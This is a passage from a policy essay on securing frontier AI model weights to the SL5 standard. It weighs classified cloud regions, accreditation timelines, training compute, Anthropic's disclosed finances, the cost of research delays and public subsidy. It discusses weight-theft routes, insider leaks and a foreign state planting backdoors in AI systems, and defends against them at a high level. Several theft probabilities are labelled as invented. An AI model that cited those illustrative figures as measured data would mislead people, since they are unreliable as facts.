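Nevo also wants the government to speed up clearances for key industry staff so that intelligence agencies can share threat information with them. This is a smaller step and could start sooner. A developer needs perhaps a dozen cleared staff, and they don't have to be its best researchers. They could learn which employees or suppliers a foreign service was targeting, though secrecy rules might stop them from telling the uncleared manager who has to act on it.

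## Are classified government cloud regions a faster route?

A developer that can't wait for its own secure buildings and vetted staff could rent computing power in a classified cloud region. A region is a group of data centers that a cloud provider operates as one unit. A classified region has no connection to the public internet, employs people with security clearances, and has government approval to hold Secret or Top Secret material. Several commercial cloud companies already run such regions for the US government.

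Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. It opened a Secret region in 2017 and has since added a second region at each level. Its GovCloud regions handle sensitive but unclassified work. All of these regions are physically and logically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Microsoft and Oracle also run classified regions, and Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that customers can install on their own sites. Oracle says it has ten regions for the US government and its customers, according to Edwards (2026), *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*.

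The Defense Department sorts cloud services by Impact Level (IL). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains that IL5 is the highest level for unclassified data and IL6 is the standard for classified data. Officials use IL7 for environments that handle Top Secret information.

### Getting a service approved

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approves cloud services for the military. For Secret work, a provider starts from the controls in FedRAMP High and adds those in CNSSI 1253, the government's rulebook for national security systems. Assessors test the service, then DISA reviews the evidence and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization. An official at each military organization that wants the service then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and grant an "authority to operate". Intelligence agencies run a similar process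 for Top Secret services.

These approvals cover services as well as buildings. A provider that adds a new product to an approved region inherits the fences, guards and network isolation, but the product itself still needs a review.

Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months putting its first isolated language model, a version of GPT-4, on a network that only the US government could reach. The service went live on May 2, 2024, but the intelligence community still had to test and accredit it. Microsoft announced its approval for Top Secret work in early 2025, roughly eight months after launch and a little over two years after the project began.

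### Models already running on classified networks

| Project | Start | Result | Time | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 | Late 2022 | Live in May 2024 | 18 months, plus about 8 for approval | About 10,000 potential users |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | January 30, 2025 | Running by August 28, 2025 | 7 months | One existing supercomputer |
| Replacing Anthropic's models in military systems | Early 2026 | About 90% done by September 10, 2026 | At least 6 months | Most of the military's classified AI work |
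| Amazon's new government capacity | November 24, 2025 | Construction due to begin in 2026 | No completion date | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts |

Los Alamos is the fastest of these cases. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) dates the agreement to January 30, 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft were to put o1 or a similar model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The laboratory still had to move Venado to a classified network at the time. By August 28, it had finished the move and was running the newer o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). NNSA (2025), the federal agency in charge of the nuclear weapons laboratories, announced this the same day.

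The laboratory already owned the building, the computer and the fences, and its staff were used to classified work. Microsoft also had a working Top Secret cloud when it began, but took more than twice as long. Its team had no earlier example to follow, and Manson reports that it also had to overhaul a supercomputer in Iowa. Later projects should go faster, and seven months may be close to what a well-prepared developer can expect for a model that only answers questions.

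Anthropic's models were the first from the Defense Department's frontier AI partners to enter its classified workflows, through the data company Palantir. In 2026 the government began removing them after a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. On September 10 the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month. Months earlier, the department had moved Maven, a military intelligence system run by Palantir, and its users were already working with OpenAI and xAI models.

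OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department in late February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with OpenAI's own safety filters and security-cleared engineers and researchers. OpenAI does not provide models to run on military devices in the field. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

In May 2026 the department signed up eight companies for its IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, contains no capacity figures, start dates or contract values. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had full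 authorization.

### Why renting looks faster

The argument for classified regions rests on the critical path. In the earlier invented schedule, a secure building opened 32 months after the first drawing. If a developer could instead move into an existing region in 7 to 18 months, the range of the Los Alamos and Microsoft projects, it would save:

32 − 18 = 14 months at least, and 32 − 7 = 25 months at most

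The people who run the provider's buildings already have clearances. A government contract also gives the developer the sponsor it needs to get its own employees cleared, and makes it eligible for the NSA-certified encryptors that private companies normally can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues mention "classified contract pathways" as one way to get better vetting than a private company can manage alone. The eight companies with agreements from May might already have such a pathway.

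A classified region helps only if it can do what the developer needs. The projects so far were much smaller than a frontier training run and had a different purpose.

### Enough chips for a training run?

Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, and Los Alamos National Laboratory ranked it the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world in August 2025. That is plenty for answering researchers' questions. To see how it compares with the needs of frontier training, assume a run of 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the threshold that California uses to define a frontier model. A Hopper chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that:

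10²⁷ ÷ (2,560 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 980 million seconds ≈ 31 years

Amazon announced a much larger expansion on November 24, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, but has not published the split among them. The table assumes the same 72-chip Blackwell racks as the one-gigawatt site described earlier, and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second per chip, again at 40 percent.

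| Share of Amazon's planned capacity | Chips | Time for the same run |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 655,000 | 18 days |
| One third (an equal share for each type of region) | 218,000 | 53 days |
| One sixth (an equal share for each of the six regions) | 109,000 | 106 days |

Even a sixth of the new capacity could train a frontier model in a few months, but one developer is unlikely to get that much, and the machines are unlikely to be in one place. A cloud region normally spreads its machines over several data centers, while the draft SL5 standard confines each weight enclave to one facility. Amazon is also building the capacity for existing and future government customers, who will want the chips for their own work. A developer training its next commercial model isn't a government customer, so it would need a contract that made the training a government project.

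Construction was not due to begin until 2026. If these data centers take as long to build as other large ones, most of the capacity will arrive around the time the Task Force wants SL5 ready. A developer that waits for it would save little time over building its own site, although Amazon would do the building.

We can't learn much about the price of security from Amazon's plan either. It would spend $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, which is less than the $50 billion per gigawatt of OpenAI's ordinary Stargate sites. But Amazon will install its own Trainium chips, which may be cheaper, alongside NVIDIA's, and some of the capacity will be unclassified.

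### Answering questions or training models

Amazon's list of services for the new regions includes SageMaker, a product for training and customizing models, so classified regions aren't limited to inference. But none of the frontier deployments described above involved training a new model from scratch. Microsoft kept its GPT-4 static. William Chappell, the executive in charge, told Manson that the model could read files but not learn from them, because otherwise it might absorb secrets from one user's questions and reveal them to another.

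That safeguard also points to a legal and practical problem for developers, who might be unable to sell a model they trained in such a region. A model trained on classified material may itself be classified. Even if all the training data were public, officials normally treat a file from a classified system as classified until someone has reviewed it, and nobody can read a trillion weights and confirm that they contain no secrets, as a reviewer could with a ten-page memo. Being unable to sell the model matters less if it is meant only for internal research, but the company's ordinary offices would lose access to it too.

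Training in a classified region would also require the developer's own researchers, because the cleared staff who come with the region maintain hardware and guard the site but can't debug a training run. The government clears only US citizens for Top Secret work, so by the earlier estimate about 420 of every 1,000 researchers couldn't work there. OpenAI's agreement requires only a small group of cleared engineers and researchers, which suits a finished model much better than one still in development.

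Researchers would also lack their usual tools. A US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. This is one person's impression, and it concerns GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform for unclassified work. The official blamed missing features, such as programming access and the ability to build agents, which the department could add without weakening security. An AI developer that moved to a classified region would still have to get its own tools through the region's approval process and update them constantly.

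### The copies left outside

Classified deployments protect the government secrets that users type into a model. They also protect the weights well inside the region, but the same weights may be stored elsewhere. OpenAI sold public access to o3 from ordinary servers while Los Alamos National Laboratory ran it on a classified network, so a thief who wanted the weights had no reason to attack the laboratory instead of those servers.

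Adding a well-protected copy even increases the risk slightly, because it gives thieves one more target. Suppose a copy on ordinary servers has a 30 percent chance of theft in a year, a copy in a classified region has a 5 percent chance, and the two are independent. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Where the weights are | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary servers only | 30% |
| Both | 1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 33.5% |
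| Classified region only | 5% |

Moving the weights to a classified region secures them only if the developer deletes every other copy, including backups, intermediate checkpoints and smaller models trained to closely match the original's outputs. The developer would also have to stop selling the model. If the model was trained on ordinary servers, an attacker may have copied the weights before the move, and deleting the originals would not undo that.

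A developer could get around part of this by splitting the training. It could train a base model on its ordinary clusters and carry out the later stages inside the classified region, so that a thief who broke into the ordinary clusters could steal only the weaker base model. This works if the later stages give the model most of its dangerous skills and can run on the chips available in the region. Neither is certain, and a well-funded state that stole the base model could try to repeat the later stages itself.

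### How far IL6 and Top Secret are from SL5

Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on IL6 and to state what SL5 adds to it. They haven't written that comparison yet, so no provider can get an exact list of what its Secret region still needs to meet SL5.

A Top Secret region starts from a stronger position, but protection equal to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information is one of 17 measures that RAND adds at SL5, on top of everything required at the four lower levels. Some of the other measures overlap with what a Top Secret site already does, such as guarding, device inspections and a fully isolated network. Others have little to do with classified documents. For example, constant inference time requires the model to take equally long to produce every answer, so that nobody can learn about its internals by timing it. The irrecoverable key policy bans any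 backup method for recovering an encryption key, even though losing the key could then make the weights unreadable.

| SL5 requirement | What a classified region probably provides | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| No link to the internet | Yes | A separate, smaller weight enclave inside the region |
| Secure buildings and guards | Yes, with the strictest rules at Top Secret | Shielded racks for protected models |
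| Vetted staff | Cleared provider staff | Clearances for the developer's own people |
| Protected cables for enclave traffic | Usually only where secrets travel unencrypted | Hardened conduit for encrypted traffic too |
| A hardware cap on outgoing data | Not as a standard feature | New equipment at the enclave's edge |
| Chips that protect the weights from the host | The same commercial chips as elsewhere | A future chip generation, or verified code |

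A classified region helps least with the chips. Venado pairs its GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors, but NVIDIA's engineers specify an Intel or AMD processor for confidential computing on that generation, so the weights on Venado apparently lack confidential computing's protection if an attacker takes over the host. The laboratory relies instead on fences, guards and cleared staff, which are good defenses against outsiders but require more trust in insiders.

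Clearances have not stopped every insider. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, many of them from the military's Secret network. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, took a large collection from the NSA in 2013. Both could reach far more material than their jobs required. A frontier model is much larger than a document, so the draft's cap on outgoing data might well stop a similar theft of weights, which is a reason to add the cap to any region that holds a protected model.

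Commercial cloud providers also offer customers dozens of services on shared infrastructure, all of which need software that someone could attack. A weight enclave should run almost nothing except approved model code. The developer would therefore want a separate section of the region, with its own hardware and few of the provider's services, which would mean paying for a custom facility on the provider's site.

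### Renting from the government

The owner of a private data center wants the developer's money, but access to a classified region also depends on the government's goodwill. Anthropic's experience shows that a developer can lose that goodwill quickly. Amazon's November 2025 announcement listed Claude among the models for its government regions, but within months the Defense Department was removing it. If Anthropic had kept its most important internal model in a region the department controlled, it might have lost access to its own research because of a contract dispute.

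Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department have their own arrangements, and a careful contract could guarantee a developer time to move its weights elsewhere. But the new site would need equal protection, so the developer would have to build the facility it had hoped to avoid. Michael drew a similar lesson for the government from the dispute, telling Vincent that it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

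### What could move now

A developer with a government contract and some cleared staff could already do these things in an existing region:

- Answer questions for government users.
- Test a model for dangerous abilities against classified knowledge, such as weapon designs that evaluators can't discuss elsewhere.
- Let a small cleared team use an internal model whose other copies the developer has deleted.
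- Fine-tune a model, if enough chips are free and the result never has to leave.

The first two are useful with or without SL5, and the first is routine. The third could protect a small number of exceptionally dangerous models within months. A model that runs on a few racks needs little of a region's capacity, so a developer that found an unexpected ability in testing could move the model there for better protection while deciding what to do. It should arrange the contract and clearances beforehand, because getting them in place would probably take longer than copying the files.

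An existing region could also host the trial suggested earlier, in which one research team works under the full SL5 rules and times its experiments. The developer would first have to install a hardware bandwidth cap and a few shielded racks there.

A developer would still need new facilities to train frontier models from scratch, to support the daily research of a whole company that employs many foreigners, and to run any enclave that needs the shielded racks and future chips at full scale. Some of these facilities could be built beside an existing classified region and share its guards, power lines and approvals. The developer would have to order the chips years ahead, but in the meantime it could keep its most dangerous model in a classified region.

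## Can frontier developers afford it?

A developer that orders secure buildings and chips years ahead has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need them. Outsiders could only guess whether a start-up had that much money until the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts ahead of its stock market debut on November 19. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of what an independent developer can pay.

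### What developers earn and spend

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion between January and September 2026, thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025, and an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, more than half of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses. The net loss was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that involved no cash. Investors hold notes that they can convert into shares, and accounting rules count the rise in the notes' value as a loss for the company.

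Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is the best guide to its current size. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, it was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion. That is consistent with an August report by Reuters, citing one unnamed source, that the annual rate was above $65 billion. Growth has slowed, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue grew by about 145 percent from the first quarter to the second and by 47 percent from the second to the third.

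| Item | Latest figure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion |
| Its computing and infrastructure costs, same quarter | $9.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| All its operating expenses, same quarter | $17.5 billion | $70.1 billion |
| Its cash and short-term investments, end of September | $131.9 billion | – |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | – | $720 to $740 billion |
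| Capital spending by SpaceX, which includes xAI, 2026 | – | $88.1 billion |

The computing figure comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The range for the four cloud giants is the sum of their October guidance, as calculated in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and covers all their data centers and equipment, including those that run ordinary websites. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports SpaceX's plan, along with a plan for $278 billion in 2027.

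The cost of a single training run is harder to find. Anthropic told investors only that frontier training can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). An older article reposted on Readwise has Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimating that a run could eventually cost as much as $100 billion. For a rough current figure, take the run of 10²⁷ calculations used for Amazon's government regions, on the same Blackwell chips. It needs about 278 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour:

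278 million × $3 ≈ $0.8 billion

That pays for the final run only and leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come first.

No frontier developer appears to publish a security budget, so spending has to be inferred from headcount. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was just him and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double. The transfer of about 150 product engineers in 2026 was much larger. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and security this autumn, and is now moving over 100 more. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to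 La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

If these publicly visible transfers add up to 300 people who cost $1 million a year each, they cost $300 million a year, a very small expense at 0.4 percent of revenue. This estimate leaves out the permanent security team and all equipment, and it includes people who work on alignment instead of security.

### Thirty billion dollars against the accounts

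Nevo's estimate of "tens of billions" for full-scale SL5 facilities could mean anything from $20 billion to $90 billion. The table spreads three readings of that estimate over three years and compares them with the midpoint of the cloud giants' guidance ($730 billion) and with Anthropic's revenue.

| Total cost | Cost per year | Share of the four giants' capital spending | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
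|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $6.7 billion | 0.9% | 10% |
| $30 billion | $10 billion | 1.4% | 15% |
| $90 billion | $30 billion | 4.1% | 44% |

The third column understates the burden on any one company because it compares the cost of one program with the combined spending of four companies. A program costing $10 billion a year would equal 4.5 percent of Amazon's capital spending, 5 percent of Google's, 6 percent of Microsoft's and 7 percent of Meta's. For SpaceX, it would equal 11 percent of planned capital spending this year but under 4 percent next year.

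Anthropic could pay $10 billion a year for security, though not comfortably. Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out items such as pay in shares, was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, so a full year at that rate would only just cover the bill. Its cash and investments could pay the bill for 13 years if nothing else drew on them, but $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, falls due in the 12 months after September. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's stock market debut raised another $81 billion. The company doesn't receive the part that came from existing shareholders selling their shares.

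These ratios change fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a cost of $10 billion a year would have been more than twice that.

Nor is it clear whether Nevo's figure is the full price of the facilities or only the extra cost of security, which matters more than the choice between $20 billion and $40 billion. If $30 billion buys whole data centers, chips included, and security adds 9 percent to an ordinary site, as in the earlier estimate for full shielding, then the extra cost is:

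$30 billion − ($30 billion ÷ 1.09) ≈ $2.5 billion

Over three years that is about $0.8 billion a year, or 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue instead of 15 percent.

But even the extra cost reaches tens of billions if a developer tries to secure everything. Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. Nine percent of that is $40 billion, or $9.5 billion a year. This calculation is crude, since those contracts also pay for electricity and the owners' profits, but it suggests that much of the cost depends on how much computing a developer secures.

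### A third of the budget

Ladish guesses that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget, which looks unaffordable at today's size. If Anthropic kept its current operating expenses of $70.1 billion and added enough security spending to make up a third of the total, security would cost $35 billion a year, about half of its revenue, and its cash and investments would last less than four years. If it instead kept its total budget the same, it would have to free $23 billion for security, nearly 60 percent of what it spends on computing.

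The same rule gives a much lower figure when applied to earlier accounts. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's operating expenses ran at about $10.4 billion a year, which would put security at $5.2 billion a year. The result has therefore grown almost sevenfold in a year. For the cloud giants, the rule gives an absurdly high figure. Adding half of their capital spending would come to about $365 billion a year, more than ten times even the $90 billion reading of Nevo's estimate. In early 2024, Ladish probably had in mind something closer to a few billion dollars a year.

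### The price of a lost month

Anthropic has already delayed training partly to improve weight security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced, among other voluntary measures, that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas reports that the company wanted to improve both the security of its weights and the model's alignment, so security accounts for only part of the delay. No incident prompted it. Smaller research projects continue and should make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

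One way to estimate the cost of a month's delay is to assume that the developer's sales growth arrives a month late. In each month of the following year, the company then sells what it would otherwise have sold the month before, so the sales it loses over the year equal the difference between monthly sales at the end and at the start. Anthropic's monthly sales averaged $5.7 billion in the third quarter. The estimate also assumes that half of each lost dollar would have been left after the cost of serving customers.

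| Case | Sales growth per month | Monthly sales after a year | Sales lost by a one-month delay | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | $7.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Middle | 5% | $10.2 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| High | 13.6%, the third-quarter pace | $26.2 billion | $20.5 billion | $10 billion |

On these values, the six-week delay costs Anthropic about $1.1 billion, $3.1 billion or $14 billion.

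In the earlier model of research speed, a developer would lose 2 months of research over three years if strict controls made a fifth of the work take 1.3 times as long. The loss would be 6 months if the controls doubled the time for a fifth of the work, and 16 months if they doubled it for four fifths.

| Months lost in three years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $20 billion |
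| 6 | $4.8 billion | $13 billion | $60 billion |
| 16 | $13 billion | $35 billion | $160 billion |

Lost time costs more than the $30 billion of construction in three of the nine cells. The loss reaches $30 billion after 3 months in the high case and nearly 14 months in the middle case. In the low case it can't reach that much, even if the developer loses 36 months. If security adds only the $4.5 billion estimated for a fully shielded one-gigawatt site, lost time costs more in seven of the nine cells, and the middle case breaks even at two months.

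The estimate could be too high. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it has, so delaying a model would free chips that it could sell to customers who are already waiting. Those chips are valuable, because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter at significantly higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. The estimate could also be too low, because it counts each lost month for only one year, and a developer that never catches up would keep losing money after that.

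A month's delay also puts a developer further behind when the field moves faster. METR, a research group, found in a 2025 study that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months most recently. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described progress since the summer as drastically faster still. If the length doubles every four months, a developer six weeks behind a rival has models that handle tasks about four fifths as long as the rival's models can. At six months behind, the tasks are about a third as long.

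As Nevo argues, preparation alone does not slow research, so a developer can pay for construction first and decide later whether to accept months of delay.

### Paying alone or together

A rich company may still refuse to pay for security if its rivals don't. Suppose one developer leads its closest American competitor by three months and adopts controls that slow its research by two months a year. After 18 months, its lead is gone. If the competitor adopts the same controls, the lead stays at three months, and both companies can pass some of the expense on to customers.

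Developers that all adopt the same controls still lose ground to developers elsewhere. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called his company's six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the controls set American labs back two months a year, a lead of that size would be gone in three to six years.

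Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that even the whole lead is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risks of AI very small takes many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China. If he's right, a developer that uses part of its few months' lead on security has less time left for alignment.

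A lead can also disappear in a single theft, which makes the price of security look lower. Take a nine-month lead over China and the invented odds used earlier, a yearly chance of theft of 30 percent that isolation cuts to 10 percent. If a theft wipes out the lead:

(0.30 − 0.10) × 9 months = 1.8 months a year

The controls therefore save 1.8 months of expected lead and lose 2 months, a nearly even trade. But a stolen model helps China catch up with every American developer, while only the company that adopted the controls loses the two months. Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons and expected that some companies would decline to pay even if a few spent everything they could.

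Developers have a mixed record when acting on their own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi took the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier by itself and would lose to rivals if it failed to automate its research. But NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the same prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining to protect weights and intellectual property. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Five weeks later, it said the delay was at least six weeks. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

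Amodei believes that a company can lead its rivals to adopt responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may work for published commitments and testing methods. I doubt it works as well for SL5, because restrictions such as windowless offices and a ban on video calls are unlikely to attract recruits.

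A delay also costs a company more as it grows. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months over safety concerns. The company had no product or customers then. It now brings in about $1.3 billion a week in sales and has public shareholders.

A start-up faces obstacles that a cloud giant doesn't. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A developer in that position needs a competitor's consent to shield a building. Anthropic also moves work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, depending on where it is most productive. Keeping a protected model on one brand of chip, in one enclave, would limit that freedom.

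Anthropic now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and is replacing outside software with its own where it can, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The big cloud companies own their buildings and could spread the cost over several AI customers, but they have less spare cash than their size suggests. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after their results, and that Alphabet and Meta plan to raise $85 billion and $95 billion by selling shares. Investors who already resent spending on chips, which earn money,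 may object even more to spending on security.

These sums would still be small next to the cloud companies' planned spending. Bank of America estimates their capital spending in 2027 at up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Ten billion dollars would be 0.9 percent of that. For companies this large, the decision to adopt SL5 depends mostly on whether it would slow their research and whether their competitors would accept the same rules.

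### The case for stopping at SL3 or SL4

Ladish thought ordinary business incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but not SL5. Someone concerned about the cost could argue that SL4 is enough. SL3 mostly requires software, staff and better-organized storage, and even SL4 doesn't require an isolated campus. Nearly all the attacks a developer will face come from amateurs, criminals and standard state operations.

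A major state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, while a criminal group may sell or publish it. Half a terabyte of compressed weights fits on a single rack, which anyone can rent, so a leak by criminals could put a dangerous model in many more hands. A developer that fears a home-made biological weapon more than a stronger China therefore gets much of what it wants from SL3.

The reply is that top states are the attackers who matter most. Ladish thought it realistic to expect them to put the leading AI companies near the top of their target lists, whereas SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th. He also argued that a government that feels far enough behind to steal a model is unlikely to stop and apply the safety methods its developer had planned, and may rush to make the model stronger. He believed states had probably stolen weights already, but offered no evidence.

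The disagreement is largely about how likely a top-priority operation is. The table uses invented yearly chances of theft and assumes the two kinds of operation are independent.

| Chance of theft in a year | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a standard state operation | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| By a top-priority operation, if few are launched | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| **Either of these** | 28% | 12% | 4% |
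| By a top-priority operation, if the developer is a main target | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| **Either this or a standard operation** | 52% | 38% | 11% |

If top-priority operations are rare, moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the risk of theft by 16 percentage points, and moving from SL4 to SL5 cuts it by only 8 more. If the developer is a main target, the reductions are 14 and 27 points. Suppose SL5 costs $10 billion a year more than SL4. It would pay for itself if a theft would cost more than about $130 billion in the first case ($10 billion ÷ 0.077) or about $37 billion in the second ($10 billion ÷ 0.267). Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion before its stock market debut, so these thresholds are roughly 9 percent and 2.5 percent of the company's value. Lost research time would raise both thresholds.

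The claim that SL4 provides most of the protection "for much less" is well founded for construction costs but doubtful for research speed. RAND expected significant productivity losses at SL4 too, and Anthropic's recent measures have already set it back at least six weeks, even though they involved no shielded walls.

A developer could run most of its work at SL4 and build a single 100-megawatt SL5 site for its most dangerous model. By the earlier estimate, this would cost roughly $450 million extra, which Anthropic earns in about two and a half days. The SL5 controls would slow only the researchers who work with that model.

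## Should governments pay part of the cost?

A company that earns enough in two and a half days to cover the extra cost of a small SL5 site doesn't obviously need help from taxpayers. The largest companies could pay, so the argument for public money is mostly that they may choose not to. A stolen model also harms people outside the company, and a company that adopts strict security alone falls behind its rivals. Governments also have some tools that no company can buy.

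### Harm that falls on other people

Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in an American AI system for use in a future war. The backdoors don't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to search for them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank that published Nevo's essay, applies the same reasoning to theft in the last part of its series *Compute in America*.

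A small model shows how much a company might underspend. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm chooses how much to spend on defense for each unit of AI it uses. The answer depends on the AI's capability (θ) and the size of the loss from a breach (λ):

defense per unit of AI = √(λθ) − 1, or zero if λθ is 1 or less

The paper is about firms that use AI, but a developer protecting its weights faces a similar choice. If λθ is 4 when the developer counts only its own losses, it spends √4 − 1 = 1 unit. If total harm, including harm to outsiders, is four times as large, the best amount for society is √16 − 1 = 3 units, three times what the developer spends. If the developer's own λθ were 1, it would spend nothing.

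Brian Jackson (2026) of RAND recalls a related worry from the years after the September 11 attacks. Businesses in a connected economy might not protect themselves if they expected others not to, because damage could still reach them through a careless neighbor. AI developers have a version of this problem when several hold models of similar strength. Take five such developers and the invented chances of a top-priority theft used earlier, 40 percent a year at SL3 and 10 percent at SL5:

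| Who adopts SL5 | Calculation | Chance that at least one model is stolen in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − 0.6⁵ | 92% |
| One developer | 1 − (0.9 × 0.6⁴) | 88% |
| All five | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |

The first developer to adopt SL5 pays the full price and lowers the country's risk by only four percentage points.

### Why paying the bill may not be enough

Suppose, using invented figures, that adopting SL5 would cost each of two rival companies $10 billion a year and save it $6 billion in expected losses from theft. If only one adopted it, its slower research would shift $8 billion of profit to the other. The table shows one company's yearly result compared with neither company adopting SL5.

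| | Both adopt | It adopts alone | Only the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public money | −$4 billion | −$12 billion | +$8 billion |
| Government pays the $10 billion | +$6 billion | −$2 billion | +$8 billion |

A company does better by refusing to adopt SL5, whatever its rival does, even if the government pays the entire bill. If the rival adopts SL5, refusing earns the company $8 billion instead of $6 billion, and if the rival refuses, adopting alone loses the company $2 billion. Public money covers the cost of security but not the revenue lost when customers leave for a faster competitor. To get both companies to adopt SL5, the government would have to pay more than $12 billion or require them to adopt it at the same time.

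Such requirements apply only within a country's borders. A RAND study that models the race to human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma concludes that competitors will still have an incentive to favor speed until they share an understanding of the global risks and develop ways to coordinate.

### Tools that only governments have

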